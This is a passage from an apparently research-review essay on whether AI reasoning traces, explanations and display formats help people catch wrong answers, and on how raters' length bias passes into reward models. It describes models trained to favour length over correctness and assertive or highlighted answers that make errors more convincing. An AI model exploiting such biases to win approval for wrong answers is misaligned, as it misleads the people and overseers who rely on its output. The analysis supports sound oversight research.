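Palod and colleagues created the two-sided explanations by asking a model for reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong, with up to 250 words for each side. People accepted 46.9% of wrong answers with these explanations, compared with 54.2% for answers with no explanation and 58.0% for one-sided explanations. Neither difference is statistically clear. Compared with one-sided explanations, the 95% interval runs from about 3 points higher acceptance to 25 points lower. But Si and colleagues also found less overreliance when people checking factual claims saw a case for each side, which makes the result more believable.

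People accepted 57.3% of all answers with the two-sided explanation, the same share as with no explanation. The two-sided explanation seems to have helped them choose which answers to accept without making them more willing to accept answers in general. With the full trace, they accepted 64.5%. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with both the two-sided explanation and the full trace, because the trace group gained about as much on right answers as it lost on wrong ones.

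The better format therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If 90% of the answers were right and people accepted answers at the same rates as in the experiment, accuracy would be about 72% with full traces and 66% with two-sided explanations. These estimates are rough because people would probably accept more answers from an AI they knew to be reliable. Two-sided explanations make more sense when the AI is often wrong or when accepting an error is especially harmful.

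People accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones, even though the two-sided explanations could be twice as long. The position the added text argues for seems to matter more than its length. If extra words persuaded people regardless of content, we would expect people to accept more wrong answers with the longer explanations.

Arguments against an answer are useful only if they are stronger when the answer is wrong. In the paper's published example, the AI has solved an integral correctly. The arguments against its answer list mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but none identifies an actual mistake in the solution. If models raise specific objections to wrong answers and only hypothetical ones to right answers, readers can learn from the difference. If a model cannot find the real error, its objections to right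 and wrong answers will look alike and may make people doubt every answer.

### Full traces and summaries on LSAT problems

Fernandes and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, in which 559 people in the United States each solved ten LSAT-style reasoning problems with a chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and the third saw its full reasoning trace before each answer. Everyone could ask the chatbot as many questions as they liked. In earlier tests, the models behind the chatbot had solved five of the ten problems.

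| | Answer only | Trace summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Average estimate of own score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

People who saw full traces scored significantly lower than both other groups. Trust was significantly higher with either kind of reasoning than with the answer alone.

The low score in the full-trace group may have causes other than the traces. GPT-5 supplied the answers and summaries for the other groups. OpenAI does not reveal GPT-5's full traces, so Fernandes and colleagues used the open-weight gpt-oss-20b for the full-trace group. They chose problems on which the two models performed equally well, but the models may still have differed in how clearly they wrote and how well they handled follow-up questions.

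The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the AI's answer, and could move on without pressing it. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have encouraged people to think for themselves, so traces may be even more harmful than the scores indicate. But the button could also have lowered scores, because anyone who skipped it had to work out the model's answer from the trace and could have missed a right answer that the other groups saw immediately.

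Fernandes and colleagues do not give separate results for the problems the models got wrong, so we cannot tell how often people accepted wrong answers, but the total scores give some indication. Someone who copied every answer would score about 5, and the full-trace group came closer to this than the other groups did. The full-trace group scored 0.72 points lower than the answer-only group. If the two groups did equally well on the problems the AI got right, the full-trace group's success rate on the problems the AI got wrong was 14 percentage points lower. But the full-trace group may instead have lost points by rejecting or not seeing the AI's right answers.

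The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner, since GPT-5 supplied both and everyone could see its answer. Scores differed by only 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 lower with summaries to 0.2 higher. Summaries could still have changed how often people accepted wrong answers. If they made people follow the AI more, gains on the five problems it got right could cancel losses on the five it got wrong. The increase in trust makes this plausible, as does the hiring experiment, where reasons condensed from a model's trace made people agree with the model more.

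### Confidence and the effort of reading

All three groups overestimated their scores, most of all the group that saw full traces (by 2.44 points, compared with 1.74 for answers alone). Fernandes and colleagues conclude that full traces inflated people's view of their own performance, but the full-trace and answer-only groups gave almost identical estimates. The overestimate was larger with full traces because people scored lower and did not notice. If people had used the traces to check the answers, some of them should have become less sure of their work.

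Neither reasoning summaries nor full traces helped people recognise which of their own answers were right. The AUC for their confidence was 0.59 with answers alone, 0.59 with summaries and 0.56 with full traces, and the differences were not significant.

The result reported by Fernandes and colleagues fits the cost-benefit theory of Vasconcelos and colleagues reasonably well. The theory predicts less overreliance when an explanation makes checking easier, as it did in the maze experiments, so a long trace that is hard to check should not help much. Fernandes and colleagues instead present their result as evidence against the theory, which they take to predict that explanations requiring more effort will reduce overreliance.

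Participants' descriptions of how they used the chatbot suggest that many did little checking. About 35% of the full-trace group mainly relied on it for answers, compared with 28% of the summary group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's reasoning. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten them.

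Traces appeared to help people judge the science problems but hurt their performance on the LSAT. Besides the different models and the button, one possible reason is that people can often solve an LSAT problem themselves, so reading a trace may replace useful work. Most people judging the science problems could not solve them, so a trace would replace less useful work. Among people who said they knew the answers to the science problems, accuracy was lower with traces, which fits this explanation, but no experiment has tested it directly.

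### Flawed reasoning behind a right answer

*Seeing the reasoning* tested how the quality of a rationale affects people checking facts. Each of 68 participants judged six answers, three with sound reasoning and three with a planted flaw in the reasoning. They accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning.

In the published example, however, the flawed rationale still reaches the right answer. The question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The rationale first places Miami in California, then contradicts itself and answers no. Someone who rejected that answer because of the bad reasoning made a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that readers notice the content of a rationale, but it does not show that sound-looking reasoning makes them accept wrong answers.

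A sentence about certainty influenced acceptance at least as much as a flaw did. People accepted 96% of answers when the added sentence expressed certainty about the reasoning and 84% when it expressed uncertainty. Showing the rationale with the answer, after a short delay or only on a click made no significant difference. With about 23 people in each of these groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

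These rationales were a few sentences long, so they resemble trace summaries more than full traces. The questions were also easy. Many people know where Miami is, for example, and could have accepted the answer without relying on the reasoning.

### Ratings of different formats

People do not seem to like reading full traces much. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had separate groups of 25 people rate different kinds of reasoning for questions about the timing of events. On a five-point scale, people rated their understanding of the reasoning at 3.46 for DeepSeek R1's full traces, 4.55 for summaries and 4.27 for post-hoc explanations. They rated mental demand at 4.65 for full traces, 2.87 for summaries and 2.92 for post-hoc explanations.

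This is evidence against the idea that traces persuade people by being easy to read. If traces do persuade, it may be because they look like hard work or because readers give up on checking them. Participants in the LSAT experiment, however, reported about the same workload with full traces as with answers alone. They could skim the traces, while people rating the reasoning had more reason to read it.

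In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for presenting an answer's reasoning, including a plain step-by-step chain, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, judged solutions that GPT-5 had written for arithmetic, factual and logic problems. The solutions averaged about four steps and were visible text that the researchers had prompted GPT-5 to write, not its hidden reasoning traces.

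People's favourite format was the plan (26%), followed by the plain chain and the solution split into smaller problems (22% each). But they said they would rely most on the plain chain and found it easiest to understand. They also located planted errors most often in plain chains. When a solution contained no error, people wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of plain chains, 19.2% of plans and 20.8% of solutions split into smaller problems.

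Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer can lead them to worse judgments, but the false alarms are weak evidence for this. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, and the percentages are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 plain chains and 5 in 24 solutions split into smaller problems. A difference of three cases could easily be due to chance. The formats also differed in wording and amount of detail, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of layout.

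*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested an interface that divides a mathematical solution into steps that can each be understood alone and lets users click to see which earlier steps each one depends on. People found it more useful and easier to use than an ordinary chain of thought. This design could make solutions easier to check, but usefulness ratings do not measure whether people catch more errors. Participants judging the science problems, for example, rated the one-sided explanation most helpful, and they also accepted wrong answers most often with it.

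### Whether longer traces go with right or wrong answers

Recent evidence suggests that reasoning traces, like ordinary answers from a single model, are often longer when the answer is wrong. In *U-Space* (2026), which used four sets of test questions, the median trace for a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median trace for a right one, depending on the set. But the lengths of traces for right and wrong answers overlapped substantially.

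*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports how well length separates right answers from wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models. People who read the models' usual explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues achieved about 0.6. The questions differed, but in mathematics at least, counting words might be a better way to tell right answers from wrong ones than reading an explanation.

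Part of the relation between length and errors may come from how researchers grade the answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* counts a response as wrong if the grading program cannot match it to one of the available options, and such responses tend to be longer. This could make length look like a better predictor of errors than it is, particularly for the Gemma models, where the difference in length was large.

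The paper also disputes an earlier claim that length becomes informative only after special training in reasoning. On MATH-500, the average AUC was 0.872 for models with this training and 0.878 for models without it. Gemma-3-27B, which did not have the training, had the highest AUC. The relation may therefore apply to ordinary step-by-step answers as well as to reasoning traces.

Longer answers may be wrong more often because the questions are harder, rather than because the extra reasoning causes mistakes. Length is also hard to use across subjects, because a trace of normal length for a geometry proof might be very long for a history question. When length was applied to a different kind of task, its AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.22, more than that of any other signal the researchers measured.

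Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right, and 60% of its wrong answers but only 25% of its right ones have a long trace. A long trace should lower a reader's confidence in the answer from 80% to about 63%, and a short one should raise it to about 88%. A reader who has to accept or reject the answer should still accept it in both cases, but one who has time to check only a few answers should start with those that have long traces.

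Most people cannot use length this way with commercial products, because they see only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. The science experiment capped summaries at 250 words, however long the original trace was. Anthropic charges developers for all the text a model generates while reasoning, even when it returns none of that text. Developers could in principle use the amount billed to warn users about unusually long reasoning, but they would have to allow for the length of the answer, which is also included in the bill.

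A summary can also remove signs of doubt. In the integral example published by Palod and colleagues, the full trace includes a question about whether a mathematical property is always valid, followed by a check. The summary includes only the step that applies the property. Whether readers lose useful evidence depends on whether traces contain more doubt when the answer is wrong.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) tested this while holding trace length constant. On H-ARC, a set of visual grid puzzles, models used more hedging words in traces that led to wrong answers. On another set of tasks, the result was inconclusive. How often models corrected themselves did not clearly differ between right and wrong answers on either set. A reader who distrusts answers whenever a model corrects itself may therefore reject right answers about as readily as wrong ones.

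## Whether people find the wrong step in a multi-step explanation

If a wrong answer comes from a mistake in the reasoning, a reader who finds the mistake can reject the answer without knowing the right one. Researchers measure how often readers find such mistakes by planting an error in an explanation and asking people whether the reasoning is sound, or which step is wrong. The question prompts people to look for errors, so they probably find more than they would while using a chatbot.

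### Why some wrong steps are hard to see

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) use the example of calculating how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The explanation gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts it from 2025 to get 33. Hubble launched in 1990, so the right answer is 35. The subtraction follows correctly from the stated year, so a reader who checks only whether each step follows from the last will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the reader has to know the launch date or look it up.

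The same wrong answer could come with a more visible mistake. If the explanation gave 1990 as the launch year and then subtracted 1992, a careful reader could notice the mismatch without knowing anything about telescopes. If it said only that 33 years had passed since the launch, the reader would have no false date to check and would have to notice that the launch year was missing.

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a real model leaving out a condition in the question. The problem asks for the largest value of ab²c³d⁴ when the four numbers add up to 10, then adds that a = 10 and b = c = d = 0, so the answer is 0. The model solved the more familiar problem, without the added condition, and gave an answer above 27,000. A reader who checks only the algebra could easily miss this, because noticing the omission requires going back to the question.

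### Contradictions, invented details and missing steps

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often people notice different kinds of error. They had a model reason step by step about 400 moral scenarios, each a picture with a short text, and decide whether the action was acceptable. They then edited a sentence that mattered to the verdict in three ways. They deleted it and smoothed over the gap (an omission), reversed its claim (a contradiction), or added a plausible detail found in neither the picture nor the text (an invention).

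Each of 800 crowdworkers saw one scenario and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict from 1 to 7. The scenarios came from a benchmark, and half of the verdicts matched its labels. These verdicts count as right in the table.

| Planted error | Reported an error | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Agreement, right verdict | Agreement, wrong verdict |
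|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.7 for omissions. These figures may overstate how well readers found the errors, because readers did not have to say where the error was. Some who said yes may have objected to something other than the planted error, as 15.5% did when there was none. If people object to sound material at that rate whatever else the reasoning contains, only about 28% noticed the missing step and 63% noticed the contradiction.

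Omissions may be hard to notice because readers supply the missing step themselves. Park and colleagues point out that people often leave out premises that seem too obvious to mention, so some readers may have seen the deleted step as unnecessary. If so, the 39.4% partly reflects disagreement about what counts as an error.

Omissions were also the hardest errors for AI models to detect. An AI checker given the same question as people caught 31% of them. When the instructions defined the three kinds of error, it caught 79%, and its false alarm rate on sound reasoning stayed at 20%. Instructions to look specifically for a missing premise raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%. Park and colleagues did not try these instructions on people, although telling raters what kind of gap to look for would be easy.

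### How the verdict affects the search for errors

People missed 45% of the contradictions when the verdict was right and 18% when it was wrong. Park and colleagues conclude that readers who agree with an outcome examine the reasoning less.

The reports on sound reasoning complicate this. When there was no planted error, people still reported one 27% of the time if the verdict was wrong and 4% if it was right. For contradictions, sensitivity was actually a little higher with right verdicts (1.9) than with wrong ones (1.5). Agreeing with the verdict seems to have made people more reluctant to report an error, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. (The 27% may not all be false alarms, since reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict plausibly has something wrong with it.)

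The agreement ratings measure acceptance of wrong answers more directly. Average agreement with wrong verdicts was below 3 out of 7 whether or not the reasoning contained an error, so error-free steps did little to persuade people. Errors in the reasoning mainly reduced agreement with right verdicts, by 0.7 to 1.2 points.

This probably has much to do with the subject. Nearly everyone has a view on whether an action is morally wrong before reading any argument about it, but few people know what share of South Americans live in Brazil. The labels "right" and "wrong" are also contestable here, because they are based on whether a verdict matches the benchmark's annotators. A participant who sided with a "wrong" verdict may have had good reasons.

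Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error agreed with the verdict less (3.30 on average) than those who did not (4.08). Finding the error may have lowered their agreement, or they may have looked for an error because they already disagreed. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not assign people to notice or miss errors.

### Confident wording

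Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning by swapping in phrases such as "perhaps" or "without doubt". People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone had no significant effect on agreement with the verdict.

The researchers take this as evidence that confident wording makes people scrutinize reasoning less, but their averages appear to include reasoning with no planted error. The three figures average 46%, close to the average for all four rows of the table (48%) and well below the average for the flawed reasoning alone (58%). Confident wording therefore made people less likely to report errors overall, and may have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections. Steyvers and colleagues found that wording an answer with more certainty raised people's confidence in it, so the two experiments differ on whether tone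 affects belief. Strong prior opinions about the moral scenarios could explain the difference.

### Graphs, code and plain text

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find errors in primary-school arithmetic, where errors are objective. Each of 125 undergraduates judged ten worked solutions in one of four layouts and named the faulty step if they thought a solution was wrong. The layouts presented the same steps as plain text, as highlighted text that readers paged through, as lines of code, or as a graph with arrows from each quantity to the next.

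| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Accuracy was significantly higher with all three interactive layouts than with plain text on both measures, but the share of solutions judged correctly did not differ significantly among the three. Differences in time between pairs of layouts were not significant.

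Nine of the ten solutions each person saw were wrong, so someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the four groups. A layout could therefore have scored well just by making people more suspicious, and the first column is a poor measure of how well people told right solutions from wrong ones. About 31 people saw each layout, and each judged only one right solution, so the experiment could hardly measure how often people called a right solution wrong.

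The location figures are better evidence because readers get no credit for calling every solution wrong, and with four to seven steps per solution, a random guess would find the faulty step only 14% to 25% of the time. Readers of plain text failed to locate about a third of the errors, even though they had no time limit and could have done the arithmetic themselves.

It is less clear that the graph caused the gain, because all three interactive layouts also kept the problem visible beside the solution, summarised the key quantities and gave each variable its own colour. Any of these features could have produced most of the gain. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy, location and response time, which is probably a copying mistake, although the figures for the separate comparisons with plain text do differ.

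Lim and colleagues found the reverse ranking. People located the planted error in 95.5% of plain chains, compared with 57.1% of solutions that began with a plan and 52.2% of those that filled in a general template. The first two percentages are consistent with 21 out of 22 plain chains and 12 out of 21 plans, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p is about .005, before correcting for the number of formats compared). The differences between formats could come partly from the problems used. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the template solutions and in those that split the problem into smaller ones, so the plain chains did not include what may have been the harder cases.

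Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning and added tools for reading it, while the other experiment added a plan or template that readers had to relate to the actual calculation. Structure may well help readers find errors if it helps them trace a number back to its source, but it may not if it gives them more to read.

### When highlighting makes wrong answers more convincing

Nguyen and colleagues tested a much smaller change. Their method has a model mark the facts in its answer that come from the question, and the interface shows each fact in the same colour in both places. The comparison version had the same text without the colours. Each of the 63 students judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

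| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.8% | 27.8% | 1.39 | 62.4 |
| Highlights | 84.5% | 45.2% | 1.14 | 47.3 |

Colour alone, with the same words and steps, raised acceptance of wrong answers by 17 percentage points. That is a larger effect than most experiments found from adding an entire explanation. If the groups were about equal in size, the published spread of scores gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 31 points. The 6-point rise in acceptance of right answers could be due to chance.

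A highlight shows that a number in the answer appears in the question. Most wrong answers also use numbers from the question, since a model can copy every figure correctly and then combine them wrongly. Readers may have taken the matching colours as a sign that someone had checked the reasoning, and they spent 15 seconds less on each answer. Highlights also draw attention to the information the answer uses and away from any condition it ignores.

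Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve accuracy in practice because models are usually right. From their figures, this holds if the model is right more than about 75% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

Zhou and colleagues took their colour coding from this method, but their readers caught more errors with it. This may be because their experiment gave readers no time limit and required them to name the faulty step. Both conditions encourage readers to trace the calculation with the colours rather than take them as reassurance. Neither experiment varied these conditions, so neither tested this explanation.

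### The same reasoning as a graph

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared text and graphs that a model had derived from the same argument. Each of 204 people answered 15 problems, saw a rationale for each and then answered again. Five of the rationales supported wrong answers. A model that had to defend a wrong answer produced these, so the flaws ran through the argument instead of coming from an edit to one sentence. The most common flaw was a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, followed by false evidence and missing evidence.

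On verbal logic problems, people who saw graphs followed wrong rationales 14 percentage points less often than people who saw text. The reduction was 20 points on hard problems, with no reliable effect on easy ones. The published coefficients imply that graphs made people reject right answers only about 3 points more often, so graphs mostly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones rather than making them more suspicious in general.

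On visual puzzles, the graphs made people reject right answers 19 percentage points more often. People also followed wrong answers about 11 points more often, according to the same coefficients, but this increase was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that argument graphs suit logic problems because readers can check the inference each arrow represents, but that on visual puzzles they add a layer of abstraction between the reader and the picture. The results of Cohen and colleagues' LSAT and visual-puzzle experiments differed in the same way.

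Even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of layout. The graph shortened each statement, and readers had to hover over a statement to see its full text or expand a branch to see more steps. People who saw graphs therefore started with fewer words to read, and the shorter display may have helped as much as the arrows did.

People rated the graphs lower for satisfaction and usability on the logic problems, where graphs helped, and higher for satisfaction and helpfulness on the visual puzzles, where they hurt. A developer who chose between the layouts based on these ratings would have picked the worse one for both tasks.

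*HANSEL* (2026) reports that, in a smaller test of tools for checking AI agents that browse the web, interactive evidence raised accuracy from 60.7% to 67.9% when the agent was wrong and from 89.3% to 96.4% when it was right. The overall difference was not significant, and the percentages are consistent with two extra correct judgments out of 28 in each case.

### Which steps the answer depends on

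A reader who finds a wrong step must also judge whether the answer depends on it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influence later ones. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time from traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, had the model continue from the altered text and recorded whether the next sentence changed in meaning. Then they showed 80 people a sentence and four earlier ones, only one of which had changed that sentence's meaning when deleted.

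People picked the influential sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither education nor experience with AI made a significant difference. The most popular choice was right on only 40% of the questions.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's trace restates these numbers, adds "let me break this down step by step" and later notes that each sprint is 60 metres. That note depended on the remark about breaking the problem down, because the model wrote something else when the remark was removed. Most readers would probably expect the note to depend on the restated numbers, but without them the model could still read the 60 metres in the problem itself.

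The experiment shows that people are poor at guessing how a model generates its text, but not that they are poor at judging an argument. A reader can check by arithmetic whether James's total follows from the numbers, without knowing which phrase prompted which. But a reader who finds a false step in a trace cannot safely infer that the model relied on it, or that correcting it would change the answer.

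Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9%, below chance, on Qwen3's. The lower score suggests that readers were drawn to sentences full of content, while some sentences that looked like filler mattered more. People also disagree about which steps matter in shorter explanations. When Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the answer, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across formats, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

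### Whether more steps hide more errors

None of these experiments varied the number of steps while keeping the content and total length the same. None reports how detection changed with the number of steps, or with whether the error came early or late. Zhou and colleagues kept to four to seven steps because they expected errors in shorter solutions to be trivial to find and longer solutions to tire people out. Their guess is reasonable, but they designed the experiment to avoid the effect of step count, so it did not measure that effect.

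Part of the difficulty is deciding what the comparison should be. If the content really stays the same, adding steps means dividing the same argument more finely. James's weekly distance can appear as one calculation, 3 × 3 × 60 = 540, or as two, with 3 × 3 = 9 sprints and then 9 × 60 = 540 metres. The second version has more places to look for a mistake, but each is easier to check. If the error is equally likely to be in any step, then roughly:

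chance of finding the error = share of steps checked × chance of spotting the error in a checked step

Suppose a reader checks every step of a five-step explanation and would spot an error in a step 60% of the time. If the same explanation were split into ten smaller steps, the reader might spot an error in a step they check 90% of the time. If they check eight of the ten, their chance of finding the error rises to 72%. If they stop after five, it falls to 45%. Smaller steps could therefore help patient readers and hurt hurried ones, and an average over both groups might show no effect.

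Longer explanations give readers more sound steps to object to by mistake, so measuring how often they detect wrong steps would not be enough to show how length affects acceptance. Someone who wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps would, if these mistakes were independent, object to at least one step in about 10% of sound five-step explanations and 64% of sound fifty-step ones. (The chance that the explanation itself contains a mistake also grows with its length.) An experiment on step count therefore needs to include right answers as well as wrong ones.

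Park and colleagues came closest to varying the number of steps when they deleted sentences from explanations, since each deletion removed a step. After the deletions, agreement with right verdicts fell by 0.7 points and agreement with wrong verdicts rose by 0.3, a difference small enough to be chance. This gives no sign that an extra step makes a wrong answer more persuasive. But the deleted sentences mattered to the verdict, so the shorter version had a worse argument as well as fewer steps.

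In the arithmetic experiment, people who paged through the solution one step at a time located more errors than people who saw it all as plain text. People who saw the code layout did about as well as those who paged through, even though it did not reveal its steps one at a time, so the colours and summaries may matter more than separating the steps. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, graphs helped most on hard logic problems, which tend to need longer arguments but are also harder in other ways.

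Reasoning traces can run from dozens to over a hundred steps, according to *When the Chain Breaks*, which surveyed nine experienced users who tried to find the errors in one. Several called it too long, and four could not trace its conclusions back to their premises because the model kept branching off and correcting itself. If people miss a third of the errors in a plain solution of four to seven steps, they may miss many more in a trace like that. They would not necessarily accept its answer more often, because a reader who cannot follow the trace may trust the answer less. None of these studies measured how missed errors or acceptance of the answer changed as the number of steps grew.

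## Length in human preference ratings and reward models

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their quality warrants. Raters with this bias who miss a wrong step are more likely to prefer a wrong answer to a right one if the wrong answer is longer. Several large collections of ratings show how often raters prefer longer answers, but very few record whether the answers were right.

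### How a preference for length becomes reward

Developers usually describe raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each answer a strength and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their strengths. With a term for length, the model becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = σ[(q_A − q_B) + γ(L_A − L_B)]

Here q is an answer's quality, L is its length, and γ is how much raters favour extra length. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the total into a probability, so a total of zero means a 50% chance.

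Suppose answer A is wrong, answer B is right, and the error lowers A's score by 0.5 relative to B's. If the two were equally long, A would win 38% of comparisons. If A is longer and the extra length raises its score by 0.8, the net difference is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 in A's favor, and A wins about 57%.

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score that combines quality and length. Training adjusts the scores until their differences match the raters' choices. In this example, the best-fitting scores put the wrong answer 0.3 above the right one. A program that always kept the higher-scoring answer would therefore always keep the wrong one, even though raters chose the right one 43% of the time.

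Developers limit this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point, and a setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by e^(0.3/λ). Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) set λ to 0.04 in *A Long Way to Go*, which would multiply the odds by about 1,800. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but a slight preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the model.

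### Length and reward in early experiments

Singhal and colleagues measured this with Llama-7B, a small language model, and three sets of preferences. Lengths in the table are in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human raters | Upvotes on a technical forum | Generated by a model |
| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
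| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

WebGPT's raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, but the reward model's scores followed length closely, probably because length is much easier to learn than quality. The reward model matched only 61.5% of the raters' choices on new pairs. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher.

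The researchers calculated the last row by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, almost none of the reward gain remained within bands. That figure is rough because training lengthened the answers so much that few bands contained answers from both before and after. With a stronger penalty that kept answers shorter, the share of the gain that remained rose to 15.1%. The method also counts any improvement that takes more words as an effect of length, such as covering a point the shorter answer missed.

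Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting models beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for standard training with the reward model. Language models rather than people judged these comparisons, and they may have a length bias too.

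But the judges' preferences depended on more than length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Training for length seems to have changed something else about the answers, perhaps how much they explained.

### Raters who favoured longer wrong answers

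In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) varied length and correctness separately by having GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 50 or 100 words, with or without planted errors. The major errors were obvious, such as a recommendation to treat stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

The researchers turned the raters' choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A group of 377 crowdworkers made the 5,280 comparisons, and 20 people with master's degrees, whom the researchers call experts, judged a sample of 200.

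| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

By the Elo formula, counting ties as half a win, a long answer with major errors would score about 58% against a short correct one when crowdworkers judge and about 31% when experts do. The crowdworker figure is very close to the one in the worked example.

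The experts and crowdworkers favored length about equally. For a correct answer, the longer version gained 133 points from experts and 121 from crowdworkers. But experts penalized errors much more heavily, with several major errors lowering a long answer's rating by 270 points among experts and only 66 among crowdworkers. A bias toward length does the most harm when raters barely notice mistakes, because the penalty for errors then does little to offset it.

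Even when asked specifically about accuracy, crowdworkers rated short answers with major errors almost as high as short correct ones (955 versus 963).

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found a similar weakness when they varied tone. They instructed models to write cautiously or assertively, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and checked a sample themselves.

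| Tone | Crowdworkers marked an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Although their instructions told them to look facts up, crowdworkers reported errors in only 2.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found errors in 24.6%. That gap is too large to be chance. The rise across tones in the researchers' own figures, from 12.5% to 24.6%, could be chance, because their percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 answers per tone.

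A separate group rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered these ratings much less than refusals did, perhaps partly because raters missed the errors. Ratings also rose with length until answers became repetitive.

### Votes collected since 2024

These experiments used very old models, but voters in more recent comparisons still favour longer answers. Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The research group LMSYS started the site, which was later renamed LMArena and then Arena.

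LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added length and formatting to the site's Bradley–Terry model. It measured the length difference relative to the two answers' combined length, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much bigger gap than 520 against 500. Length mattered much more than formatting, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text.

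The length coefficient has hardly changed since. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) put it at 0.238 in April 2025, after also accounting for tone and emojis. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes up to July 2025, describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time.

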